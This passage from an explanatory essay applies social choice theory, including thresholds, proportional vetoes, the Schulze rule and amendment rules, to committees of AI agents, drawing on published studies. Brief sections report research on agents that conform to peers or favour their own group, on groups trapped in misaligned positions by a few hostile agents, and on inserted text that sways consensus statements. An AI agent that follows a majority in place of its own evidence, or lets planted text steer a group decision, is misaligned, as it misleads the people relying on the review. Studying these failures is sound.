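| Unanimous consensus | 40.2 | 43.5 | 58.3 | 65.4 |
| Voting | 37.5 | 56.7 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

The threshold made almost no difference. With three agents, majority and two-thirds consensus both require two to agree, so the 1.6-point gap between them on reasoning with the 70B model reflects chance variation. The differences between either rule and unanimity are no larger. Discussions took longer under unanimity. On one general knowledge test, about 80 per cent of discussions with the 8B model ended in the first round under the two lower thresholds, compared with 60 per cent under unanimity.

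Much of the 13.2-point advantage for voting comes from a test based on murder mysteries, where voting led by 26.4 points. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg's thesis on the same experiments, advises caution about this result because the 8B model had trouble following the instructions under the consensus rules. With the 70B model, which had no such trouble, consensus did slightly better than voting on the mysteries. On the thesis's test of difficult mathematics, the 70B agents scored 23.2 per cent with consensus and 12.0 per cent with voting, while a single 70B model that reasoned step by step scored 26.7 per cent. These results do not support a general rule that agents should vote on reasoning tasks.

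One difference that appeared with both models was on a reading test, where voting scored about 13 points higher overall than consensus because it did better on questions that the passage answered. When the passage contained no answer, the 8B agents did better with consensus, and stricter thresholds tended to help. Those questions resemble reviewing an unsound draft, since agents have to reject an answer that looks plausible. On this test, a stricter rule guarded better against false answers but missed more true ones.

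Approval voting failed because the agents approved most of the answers and kept producing ties. This was the main reason 59 per cent of discussions with the 8B model reached the five-round limit on the general knowledge test. Agents in simulated societies also often approve nearly every proposal, and a high threshold cannot filter out errors if voters rarely say no.

### What discussion adds

Agents that share a goal should, in principle, gain from exchanging evidence before they vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this on seven benchmarks by comparing two groups of five agents, one that debated and one that answered separately and took a majority vote. The table shows average accuracy.

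| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five agents, best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |

For Qwen, voting's advantage over debate came from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99 per cent of the time and that form of debate 76 per cent. The two methods were about equally accurate on the other six benchmarks, so debate added little there. Longer debates usually reduced accuracy, and Kaesberg and colleagues also found that accuracy fell slightly when agents talked for more rounds before voting.

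Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which agents count answers. Suppose an agent's belief gives a weight of 3 to the correct answer and 2 to a wrong one, so it has a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly. It then sees five answers from agents with the same belief and adds 1 to the matching weight for each. On average, three of the five are correct, so the weights become 6 and 4, and the chance of a correct answer is still 60 per cent. A particular debate can move the agent either way, but its expected belief stays the same from round to round, which makes the process a martingale.

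The model leaves out the possibility that an agent recognizes a correct argument. The mathematics agents in an earlier example did more than count votes when they moved from 17 to the correct answer of 13. Debate improves on voting only if correct arguments persuade agents more often than incorrect ones. Choi and colleagues got better results when they changed the debate to give correct answers more influence. Their main tests used small language models. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, debate improved, but voting still accounted for most of the gain.

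### Seven copies are not seven checks

Voting among copies of a model works best when their mistakes are random, as they often are in arithmetic. If the model consistently overlooks a certain kind of error, all the copies will overlook it. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the errors of three trading signals from language models had a correlation of 0.96. A majority vote of the three was right 59.9 per cent of the time, about the same as a single signal. If the signals had been independent, the vote would have been right 64.9 per cent of the time.

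A standard formula converts the average correlation r between n voters' errors into an equivalent number of independent voters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For the trading signals, this gives 1.03. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent voters (*Odds Law*, 2026).

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, taking the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of items and its best member on 71.8 per cent. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9 per cent of those unanimous answers were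 correct. Independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. Weighting the models' votes by accuracy, or combining them by other established methods, recovered at most 11 per cent of the shortfall.

To see how this affects a threshold, suppose that the seven reviewing agents all share one judgement on 40 per cent of drafts and judge the rest independently. Each agent's error rates stay at 5 per cent for sound drafts and 30 per cent for unsound ones, and the correlation between any two agents is 0.4.

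| Votes needed | Sound drafts that pass | Unsound drafts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.0% | 19.6% |
| 5 | 97.8% | 13.7% |
| 6 | 95.3% | 12.2% |
| 7 | 79.9% | 12.0% |

Unanimity now lets through about one unsound draft in eight, instead of one in 4,600. No threshold can bring the figure below 12 per cent, because every vote is wrong when the shared judgement is wrong. Requiring seven votes instead of six blocks another 15 per cent of sound drafts but only another 0.2 per cent of unsound ones. If the agents always shared one judgement, every threshold would pass 95 per cent of sound drafts and 30 per cent of unsound ones.

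Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured such effects in 174,384 votes by 28 language models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and Li and Hai knew which items were sound. They estimated correlations in an underlying score that determines each vote, which is a different scale from Kohli's. Repeated samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three samples was hardly better than one sample. Pairs of open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Under Li and Hai's statistical model, if each agent is right 80 per cent of the time and the correlation is 0.6, a majority vote is wrong about 14 per cent of the time even with infinitely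 many agents.

Li and Hai then used half of the items to choose a threshold for each committee and the other half to test it. Compared with simple majority, choosing the threshold based on the seriousness of each mistake and the models' error rates reduced the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Taking correlations into account reduced it further to 50.77 and changed the chosen threshold in about 41 per cent of cases. Most of the benefit came from matching the threshold to the seriousness of the mistakes, which a designer can do without measuring correlations. But the items had clear right answers, so the error rates may not apply to reviewing a long policy.

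A count of agents can also hide how few models are behind a decision. If five of the seven reviewers run on one model, those five can meet a two-thirds threshold on their own. Requiring yes votes from at least two models would prevent this, but models from different developers may still make the same errors. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear link between models belonging to the same family and sharing errors on unsound items. A better check is to plant known errors in test drafts and see which agents miss the same ones.

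### Agents that follow the majority

Agents can also lose their independence during the vote if they see how others have voted. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models abandoned their own judgement for it in 13.3 per cent of trials, and in 6.7 per cent when they reasoned step by step first.

Conformity also depended on how the peers were labelled. Without step-by-step reasoning, it rose to 16.7 per cent on average when the peers belonged to the model's own group, such as AI systems or the same model family, and fell to 7.6 per cent when they belonged to another. Even with an arbitrary division into blue and green groups, conformity to the other colour fell to 4.2 per cent. The models were discounting the source rather than checking the answer, so their resistance is not a sign of better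 judgement. Ballots that hide who cast each vote would remove the group cue.

Large groups of agents can reach complete agreement without any evidence. In an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues, which Öz (2026) describes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, agents chose between two meaningless options. One at a time, they saw everyone else's current choice and chose again. Most of the ten models tended to adopt the more popular option, so a small early lead could grow until the whole group agreed. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet still converged with 1,000 members, the largest size tested. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) finds that conformity can trap groups of individually aligned agents in misaligned positions, and that a few hostile agents can cause a shift that persists after they stop interfering.

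If agents vote in sequence and in public, a unanimous result may contain little more information than the first few votes. Collecting all the votes before revealing any of them avoids this. Kaesberg and colleagues found a similar benefit earlier in the process. Accuracy on one reasoning test rose by 7.4 percentage points when agents wrote their first answers separately and then saw only one another's solutions from the previous round.

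Secret first ballots matter most when only one agent has found the error. In classic experiments on people, one ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. Soffer and colleagues' models showed no such effect when the ally came from the same group as the majority. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally to the other, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent. An agent that finds a false statement in the incident report may therefore fail to persuade the other six, and under simple majority the company would publish the false statement. Only a unanimity rule or a veto would let that agent stop the report alone.

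## Giving minorities veto power in proportion to their size

If every agent has a veto, a single agent can block any draft, good or bad. A compromise is to let each group of agents rule out a share of the drafts in proportion to its size. Three agents out of ten could then exclude about three tenths of the drafts, whatever the other seven wanted. An ordinary veto leaves the fallback text in place, but under this rule one draft always survives, so the group cannot deadlock.

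The economist Hervé Moulin developed the idea in 1981, and Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, set out his definition. With m drafts and n agents, a coalition of k agents can rule out

⌈mk/n⌉ − 1

drafts, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Because of the "minus one", all n agents together can rule out every draft except one.

A coalition blocks a draft if its members all prefer the same set of other drafts to it and have enough vetoes to rule out everything outside that set. The proportional veto core is the set of drafts that no coalition can block. Unlike the core under a voting threshold, it depends on how many other drafts a coalition prefers, not just on whether it prefers one.

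### Ten agents and eleven drafts

Suppose ten agents must choose a retention period from eleven drafts, which range from 10 to 60 days in steps of five. Seven agents want 10 days, three want 60, and each prefers drafts closer to the number it wants. Seven agents therefore rank the 10-day draft first and three rank it last, so it beats every other draft by seven votes to three.

When there is one more draft than there are agents, the formula gives k agents exactly k vetoes. The three agents can therefore block X and the drafts for 15 and 20 days. Any one of them could block X alone, because it takes only one veto to block a last choice. The other seven agents can block the seven drafts from 30 to 60 days, which leaves 25 days as the only draft in the core.

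No voting threshold produces the 25-day compromise. If seven votes or fewer are enough, the seven agents can adopt 10 days. If a draft needs eight or more, any fallback from 10 to 60 days stays in place. The compromise is also the average of the ten ideals, though that match depends on the drafts being evenly spaced.

The three agents would sometimes prefer an ordinary veto to proportional ones. Proportional vetoes protect them from the majority's favourite but take away their power to keep the existing text. If the fallback were 45 days, an ordinary veto would let them keep that period, which is 15 days from their ideal, whereas proportional vetoes would leave them 35 days away.

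Ianovski and Kondratev use an example to help show when this trade is worthwhile. Of 100 people, 60 rank three options a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a. The 40 can veto one option and choose a, while the 60 veto c, which leaves b. If the options are candidates for president, they point out, a is a sensible choice, since 60 per cent of the public would keep challenging b. If the options are meeting times, b is better, because choosing a would leave the hall half empty. A policy that every department must carry out is more like the meeting than the presidency.

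A group's veto power also depends on the number of drafts. With only three drafts, a group needs at least 34 of 100 people to veto one. With a long list, even small minorities can veto at least one draft.

### Striking drafts one at a time

In 1978, Dennis Mueller proposed a procedure called voting by veto. Each agent contributes a draft, and the status quo is added to the list, so there is one more draft than there are agents. The agents then take turns striking the remaining draft they like least, and the group adopts the last one left.

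In the retention example, one of the three agents might begin by striking 10 days. One of the seven then strikes 60, the next strikes 55, and so on. After ten strikes, only 25 days remains. The order of the strikes doesn't affect the result here, but it can when the core contains several drafts.

The survivor belongs to the core, so the core is never empty. Suppose that x survives but a coalition of k agents could block it. The coalition has k vetoes, so at most k drafts lie outside the set of drafts that all its members prefer to x, and x is one of them. Each member must have struck a draft it liked less than x, because x was still available. All k strikes therefore fell on the other drafts outside that set. There are at most k − 1 of those, and each strike removes a different draft, so this is impossible.

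For other numbers of drafts, Moulin divided each draft and each agent's veto into smaller units. Ianovski and Kondratev propose a version without turns, called veto by consumption. All agents "eat" their least favourite draft at the same speed, and when a draft is gone, those eating it move on to their next least favourite. The last draft to disappear wins. In the retention example, the three agents finish the 10-, 15- and 20-day drafts while the seven finish the drafts from 60 days down to 30. Both groups then eat the 25-day draft, which wins because it is the last one left.

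The core is never empty, but it can be too large to narrow the choice much. In an example from Ianovski and Kondratev, four voters choose among five options and only one option is in the core. When a fifth voter joins, the core grows to four of the five options. With equal numbers of voters and options, k voters can rule out only k − 1 options, so no voter can block an option alone.

Their simulations with random rankings show the same effect. With ten voters, the core contained on average about four of eleven options (36 per cent), but about seven of ten (71 per cent). Adding one more draft could therefore make the rule much more decisive. Moulin proved that no rule that treats agents alike and always leaves at least one draft can guarantee a smaller core, so choosing among the remaining drafts requires a second method. Veto by consumption almost always picked a single winner in these simulations.

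Agents may also strike drafts strategically. An agent can use its veto on another draft if it expects someone else to strike its least favorite. Earlier theoretical work found that equally sophisticated voters should still reach the same outcome as honest voters, but AI agents running on different models may not be equally sophisticated. The procedure does help with agents that tend to approve nearly every proposal, since each must name the draft it likes least.

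### What a longer list does

Agents veto individual drafts, so whoever writes the list of drafts can affect how much each group's vetoes achieve. Suppose someone adds ten rewordings of the 60-day draft to the original eleven drafts. With 21 drafts, the three agents can rule out six and the seven can rule out fourteen. The three rule out everything from 10 to 35 days. The seven use eleven vetoes on the 60-day drafts and the other three on 55, 50 and 45 days. This leaves the 40-day draft, whereas the original list produced a result of 25 days.

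A list can also favour the majority. If all ten agents propose their own ideals under Mueller's procedure, the list contains seven 10-day drafts, three 60-day drafts and the 65-day fallback. The three agents can strike only three of the seven 10-day drafts, so 10 days wins. Proportional vetoes therefore protect a minority only from drafts that make up a small part of the list, and the majority can increase a draft's share by proposing it repeatedly.

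### How the Habermas Machine chooses a statement

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses a voting rule chosen partly for its resistance to duplicated drafts. The system generates many statements for a whole group and holds simulated elections among them, rather than building a coalition draft by draft. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, who usually worked in groups of five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

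Each person first wrote a private opinion. One language model then wrote candidate group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), the system sampled 16 statements four times, keeping the predicted winner each time. The members ranked the four finalists themselves. They then wrote critiques of the winner, which the system used to write revised statements for another vote.

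*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system that also chose among 16 candidates. The system predicted a numerical agreement score for each person and could maximise the average score, the score of the person who agreed least, or something in between. In an experiment, these options did not differ reliably in average or minimum agreement. This is a reason not to expect too much from the selection rule, which may make little difference if the candidates are similar.

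The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of scores. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that adding up scores assumes strength of feeling is comparable between people and may reward those who exaggerate. The system combines the rankings with the Schulze rule. If one statement beats every other in a head-to-head vote, it wins. If there is a cycle, the rule compares chains of victories, measuring the strength of each chain by its weakest victory.

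Suppose nine agents prefer A to B by seven votes to two, B to C by six to three, and C to A by five to four. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of six, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of five, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because its direct victory has a strength of seven and B's chain back to A through C has a strength of five. A therefore wins. In the retention example, there is no cycle, and the Schulze rule picks 10 days, the draft that the three agents like least.

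### Did the majority get its way?

Chooi and colleagues object to the Schulze rule on this basis. They call it inherently majoritarian because it will override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. They argue that a group that wants common ground should use a rule guaranteed to respect minorities in every discussion, not just on average.

On average, the Habermas Machine seems to give minorities weight at least in proportion to their size. Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and statements into embeddings, placed them on a line from disagreement to agreement, and estimated how much each group statement reflected the majority's and the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first winning statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques.

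The Schulze rule chose the winner in both rounds, so it cannot explain the increase by itself. The critiques gave the drafting model new material, and minorities seem to have gained influence through what it wrote. Other results were less favourable to minorities. Outside readers thought the Habermas Machine's statements captured the majority view better than those of human mediators, but found no clear difference in whether they included the minority view. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. Persuasion could explain these changes, but the weights do not rule out that some groups ignored a minority altogether.

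The second defence is that near-copies of a statement do not split the vote under the Schulze rule. Suppose 60 people like three almost identical statements equally and divide their votes evenly among them, while 40 people choose a fourth. The fourth wins under plurality voting, with 40 votes against 20 for each of the others. Under the Schulze rule, any of the three beats it by 60 votes to 40.

Chooi and colleagues reply with an example in which a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins under the Schulze rule. The rule resists duplicates, so the 99 neutral statements count for no more than one. With proportional vetoes, even one member of a group of five could rule out 19 of the 100 statements, and would need only one veto to remove the insult.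 Chooi and colleagues add that the Schulze rule's guarantee covers only statements that every voter treats alike, so similar but distinct statements can still change the result.

Duplicates on the list can also affect the outcome under proportional vetoes, so the dispute is partly about who writes the list. Proportional vetoes suit a list whose make-up the agents accept as fair. If anyone can add duplicates, the Schulze rule is more suitable.

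Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper that the original system had no special mechanism for producing a representative range of candidates, beyond avoiding exact repeats. They add that a designer could replace the voting rule with one that gives minorities more influence. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people using an AI mediator must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. If AI agents took part instead, they could rank every candidate themselves, and the system would not need to predict their rankings.

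### When the list has no end

A language model can write an almost unlimited number of statements, so a coalition's vetoes can no longer be a number of drafts. Chooi and colleagues replace the list with a probability distribution, such as the statements a model produces in response to a fixed prompt. A coalition blocks a text if

(share of agents in the coalition) + (share of texts they all prefer) > 1 + ε.

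The share of texts is the probability that a newly drawn text belongs to the preferred set. The margin of tolerance is ε. A text's critical ε is the smallest ε at which no coalition can block it, and a lower value means better common ground. In the retention example, three tenths of the agents prefer ten of the eleven drafts to X. These shares add up to about 1.21, so X has a critical ε of about 0.21. The 25-day draft has a critical ε of zero.

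Some tolerance is necessary because an endless list may have no best text. If every agent prefers draft 2 to draft 1, draft 3 to draft 2, and so on forever, the agents together can block any draft. With a positive ε, acceptable texts always exist, and a newly drawn text is acceptable with probability at least ε.

For ε = 0.1, 30 random texts have about a 95 per cent chance of including an acceptable one, but the group still has to identify it, which is harder than producing it. Chooi and colleagues' method draws a large sample of texts, then repeatedly picks an agent at random and removes that agent's least favourite until one text remains. The number of texts and questions needed does not depend on the number of agents, but it grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε requires about four times as many.

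No method can do substantially better in the worst case. Suppose half the agents prefer text A and half prefer text B, and the model produces one of them slightly more often. The more common text is the acceptable one, and identifying it is like detecting a slight bias in a coin. For ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula in the proof gives a sample size of about 10,800 texts. This number is conservative, and much smaller samples worked well in the experiments.

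Choosing the distribution is still a political decision. Chooi and colleagues suggest using a fairly neutral model, or drawing an agent at random and writing a text from its point of view. The second option gives each agent equal influence over which texts are written, but a large majority would then supply most of them, as the seven agents did when every agent proposed its ideal text.

### Comparing the rules

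To compare voting rules, Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini play 100 people with different backgrounds and opinions. For each of six political topics, it wrote one statement per person and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. Each rule was given only 20 voters and 20 statements, but the critical ε of its choice was calculated from the full set. The comparison also included new statements that a GPT model wrote as common ground. The table gives the mean critical ε in percentage points, with six-topic averages calculated from the published results.

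| Method | Abortion | Average of six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borda count (points for each rank) | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.47 |
| Model-written, with voters' rankings | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Model-written, with topic only | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 1.80 |
| Plurality | 8.65 | 3.37 |

Veto by consumption did best, as expected, since the measure is built around proportional vetoes. Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics, probably because a statement can be the favourite of a few voters and intolerable to many others. Chooi and colleagues found the same ranking of the standard rules in collections of real votes.

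The Schulze rule's critical ε was about ten times that of veto by consumption, but both were small. Even on abortion, the Schulze rule's choices exceeded the blocking limit by only about one percentage point, compared with 21 points for X in the retention example. The majoritarian objection is therefore much stronger for a group with two firmly opposed blocs than for the mixed populations in this experiment.

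Model-written statements were less dependable. With access to the voters' rankings, the model did better than the Schulze rule on abortion and policing but worse on the other four topics. When all the simulated voters were conservative, its critical ε on abortion rose to 19.8 points, worse than the 17.5 for a random statement. Giving the model descriptions of the voters reduced this to 10.7, while veto by consumption stayed at 0.13. Statements a model writes to express common ground may reflect the general population more than the particular group of voters.

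All these preferences were synthetic, and the same model wrote the statements and ranked them. The simulated voters had nothing to gain or lose from the result. The experiment shows how the rules perform on rankings produced by a language model, but not whether agents with conflicting instructions would accept the winning text.

### Building fairness into the writing

Selection rules can only choose among texts a model has already written. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, instead apply a fairness rule as the model chooses each token. They represent each agent by a language model prompted with that agent's opinion, and measure how well a possible next token suits the agent by the probability this model gives it.

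One of their methods produces a lottery over complete statements, with probabilities chosen to maximise the product of the agents' expected benefits. If seven agents value only statement X and three value only statement Y, X gets a 70 per cent chance and Y gets 30 per cent. No group can use its proportional share of the probability to make some of its members better off and none worse off. This guarantee applies only before the draw, so the three agents still get nothing if X is chosen.

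*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) avoids the draw by producing several statements and dividing the available length among them in proportion to support. If nine agents hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, nine tenths of the text goes to the majority's view. This works for a report on what the agents think, but two contradictory statements cannot serve as one binding rule.

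For a single statement, Blair and Larson search for the wording that best suits the worst-off agent. Their beam search repeatedly extends several promising openings by a token and discards the weakest. They measured the results by perplexity, which is lower when the model representing an agent gives the text's tokens higher probability. The table shows the worst-off agent's perplexity, averaged over three scenarios from the Habermas Machine's data.

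| Method | Worst-off agent's perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Looking four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete statements | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with a prompted model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 |

The comparison favours beam search because beam search optimised the measure used to judge it. The original Habermas Machine statements also came from a different model, so the Llama model that did the scoring may have assigned them lower probabilities. In a separate test with 42 people, such scores correlated positively but fairly weakly with people's own ratings. Blair and Larson offer no fairness guarantee for a single statement, while the proportional veto core provides one relative to a given list.

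Both approaches also depend on what participants submit. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, finds that inserted text can sway consensus statements, especially when opinions are closely divided. Blair and Larson recommend treating their system's output as material for further discussion, not as a binding decision, until researchers understand the method better. A drafting group could follow that advice by adding the system's statement to its list of drafts and letting the agents strike it like any other.

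## Adopting a text and changing it later

Once a group adopts a text, that text becomes the fallback for every later vote. A high threshold for amendments therefore protects whatever passed first, whether or not it deserves protection, an effect political scientists call entrenchment.

Suppose the 10-day agent controls the first ballot in the retention dispute and passes a 16-day period with four votes. If the 60-day agent had controlled the ballot, it would have passed a 60-day period. The table shows which periods could later replace each text.

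| Votes needed to amend | Periods that can replace 16 days | Periods that can replace 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | between 16 and 64 | between 20 and 60 |
| 5 | between 16 and 44 | between 40 and 60 |
| 6 | between 16 and 24 | none |
| 7 | none | none |

If four votes are enough to amend the text, the group can move from either text to 40 days, so the choice of first proposer has no lasting effect. If amendments need all seven votes, whichever text is adopted is permanent. The 10-day agent alone can then keep the period at 16 days, although the other six want a longer one and three of them voted against adopting 16.

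### One threshold to adopt, another to amend

A group has reason to set a lower threshold for adopting its first text than for amending it, because a failed first vote can leave it with no rules, while a failed amendment leaves the existing rules in place. But a text that will be hard to change should have wide support before it takes effect. If adoption takes four votes and amendment takes five, four agents can adopt a flawed text that four votes will not be enough to fix. Agents also have more reason to hold out in the first vote if amendments are hard to pass, because the stakes are higher.

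Provisional adoption is one way around this. Suppose four votes put a retention period into force for a month, after which the 65-day period returns unless five agents confirm the new one. The 16-day text would get only four votes, so a proposer that prefers 10 days but wants a lasting text would have to offer at least 36. However, the company can't recover any logs it deletes during that month.

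A group can also change its amendment threshold. The nine agents that disagree about retention and notice form three blocs, which want 40/40, 70/40 and 40/70. Under simple majority, the last two blocs can replace 40/40 with 55/55 by six votes to three. They could then use the same six votes to require unanimity for all later changes. Any change from 55/55 would move the text further from what at least one of those two blocs wants, so the outvoted bloc could never get the text changed.

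A simple safeguard is to require the larger of the old and new thresholds, which in this case means nine votes to introduce unanimity. But a group that starts with unanimity by mistake also needs nine votes to drop it. Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon address this kind of problem in *How to Amend a Constitution?* (2021). They consider that a group's first voting rule may be flawed, and set out conditions for amending supermajority rules.

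### Would a voting rule survive a vote on itself?

The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson asked in 2004 which voting rules a group would keep if it could vote to replace them. Each agent compares rules by how often it expects to get its way, as in the Rae–Taylor theorem. A rule is self-stable if no alternative can win enough votes under that rule to replace it.

*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) summarises their result that only simple majority is stable when a group uses the same threshold for ordinary decisions and for changing the threshold. The earlier figures for seven agents illustrate why. An agent that is equally likely to favour or oppose any draft gets its way 65.6 per cent of the time under simple majority and 50.8 per cent under unanimity, so all seven agents would vote to replace unanimity with simple majority.

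This reasoning depends on the agents having similar prospects. Suppose instead that three of the seven favour every draft, while the other four each favour half of them, independently of one another. The table shows how often each kind of agent gets its way.

| Votes needed | Agents that favour every draft | Agents that favour half |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93.8% | 56.3% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 6 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
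| 7 | 6.3% | 56.3% |

Under a four-vote rule, the four more sceptical agents would raise the threshold to five. The five-vote rule would then survive, because only the other three agents want to go back. But if changing the threshold had taken five votes from the start, the four-vote rule would have survived too. Barberà and Jackson allow for such two-level constitutions, which set one threshold for ordinary drafts and another for changes to the voting rule.

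### From majority rule to rule by one agent

Barberà and Jackson considered only rules that count every agent's vote equally. Gafni drops that restriction and gets a much less reassuring result. Suppose three agents start with simple majority, and each independently favours half of all drafts. Two votes could then replace simple majority with rule by one agent. The table shows how often each agent would get its way.

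| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two agents can pass a draft | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Agent 1 or agent 2 can pass a draft alone | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Agent 1 decides | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Agents 1 and 2 neither gain nor lose from the first change, so they might vote for it. Agent 1 can then make the second change without anyone else's consent. Gafni proves that if preferences meet these assumptions and indifferent agents may vote for a change, the only voting rule sure to survive is one that lets a single agent decide. The proof covers all rules under which extra support never hurts a draft and unanimous votes decide the outcome.

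If indifferent agents always vote to keep the existing rule, the first change fails. Human voters may well tend to do this, but agents that approve nearly every proposal would not. A designer could tell agents to vote no on any change to the voting rule unless they expect to benefit from it.

Gafni shows that, even with that instruction, only three kinds of rule survive every possible expectation about future drafts, assuming that all the agents share the same expectations. Either one agent decides, a fixed committee of three decides by majority, or one agent holds a veto and needs the support of one other agent from a fixed list. Simple majority is therefore one of these rules in a group of three but not in a group of seven.

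A separate threshold for changing the voting rule helps keep the rule in place. If an odd number of agents decide ordinary drafts by simple majority and need unanimity to change that rule, majority voting survives whatever the agents expect. Any other rule would sometimes let the minority win, which disappoints more agents than it pleases. The average agent would therefore do no better, so the agents could not all gain from the change.

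Unanimity does not protect every rule in this way. Suppose nine agents in three equal blocs need seven votes to pass a draft, and they expect three equally likely drafts, each supported by a different pair of blocs. With only six votes each, none would pass, so each agent would get its way only on the draft it opposed. If the threshold were six, all three would pass, and each agent would get its way on the two it supported. All nine agents would therefore vote to lower the threshold, even though they would lose the seven-vote rule's guarantee of a stable text when they disagree about two numbers.

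Agents that look further ahead may refuse a tempting change. In the three-agent example, agent 2 has a good reason to reject the first step if it expects agent 1 to take the second. Gafni used a computer to check every weighted voting rule for groups of four and five, and found that foresight made additional rules stable. Some of these balanced benefits better than the rules that are stable without foresight.

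Gafni is also sceptical of two-level constitutions, because control over budgets, appointments and emergencies can make the higher rule ineffective. The power to expel members has the same effect. If four of seven agents can expel the other three, the four who remain can meet any amendment threshold, including unanimity. A higher threshold for amendments therefore also needs to apply to decisions about who can vote.

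### Stopping a cycle with a ranking

A ranking can keep the fallback from cycling without a higher amendment threshold. Schulze's method produces a transitive ranking, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. A group could have its agents rank every draft and let a draft replace the fallback only if the method ranks it above the fallback.

In the earlier example with nine agents, the method ranks the drafts A, B, C, although C beats A by five votes to four. The group could move from C to B and then to A, but C could not replace A. If the margins were equal and the method produced a tie, the fallback would stay in place. The order prevents cycling only while the agents' rankings and the list of drafts stay the same. A new draft can change the order of the old ones, and the group could then start switching between drafts again.

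### Paragraphs that have to keep their support

*A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing* (Finanser and Talmon, 2025) combines adoption and amendment in a single process. At any time, an agent can propose a paragraph, approve or disapprove one, or withdraw a vote. Software updates the document after each action. In the simplest version, the document includes a paragraph as long as at least half of the votes on it are approvals.

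They measure an agent's satisfaction as the share of the paragraphs it voted on that are in or out of the document as it wanted. If an agent votes on ten paragraphs, each vote counts for a tenth. Suppose nine such agents approve a paragraph, and one agent that votes on nothing else rejects it. The votes in favour add up to 0.9 and the vote against counts for 1, so leaving the paragraph out gives the higher total satisfaction. Maximising this measure can therefore reward agents for voting on as little as possible.

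Finanser and Talmon call a rule stable if, after any history of events, some further events could settle the document for good. They prove that no stable rule always maximises satisfaction. Whatever the document contains, enough later votes against one of its paragraphs can outweigh the votes for it. A rule that maximises satisfaction must then change the document, so the document can never be settled for good.

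Their compromise is to discount support as the process goes on. If a share x of the votes on a paragraph are approvals, its score after t events is

x · exp(−tα(1 − x)),

where α sets how quickly the discount grows. The paragraph stays in the document while its score is at least 0.5. Take a paragraph with three approvals and two disapprovals, so that x is 0.60. With α = 0.1, its score after 16 events is 0.60 × exp(−0.64), or 0.316. The paragraph drops out even though a majority still supports it. In fact, it would already have dropped out after five events.

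A paragraph with no opponents keeps a score of 1 indefinitely. The next table shows how many approvals a paragraph needs if 20 agents have voted on it and α is 0.1.

| Events so far | Approvals needed out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 16 | 15 |
| 50 | 18 |
| 100 | 19 |
| 129 or more | 20 |

The rule starts as a simple majority and ends as unanimity. A high amendment threshold ordinarily protects the existing text, but under this rule paragraphs already in the document must meet the rising threshold too, so paragraphs become both harder to add and easier to remove. After 129 events, any one of 20 agents can remove a paragraph by voting against it.

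The count t includes events anywhere in the document, so an opponent of the three-to-two paragraph could help remove it by repeatedly casting and withdrawing votes on other paragraphs. Finanser and Talmon point out a similar weakness in "harsh" rules, which freeze the document after a set number of events. If the limit is seven, one agent can use all seven and leave none for the others. Counting only one event per agent in each round would make both tricks harder.

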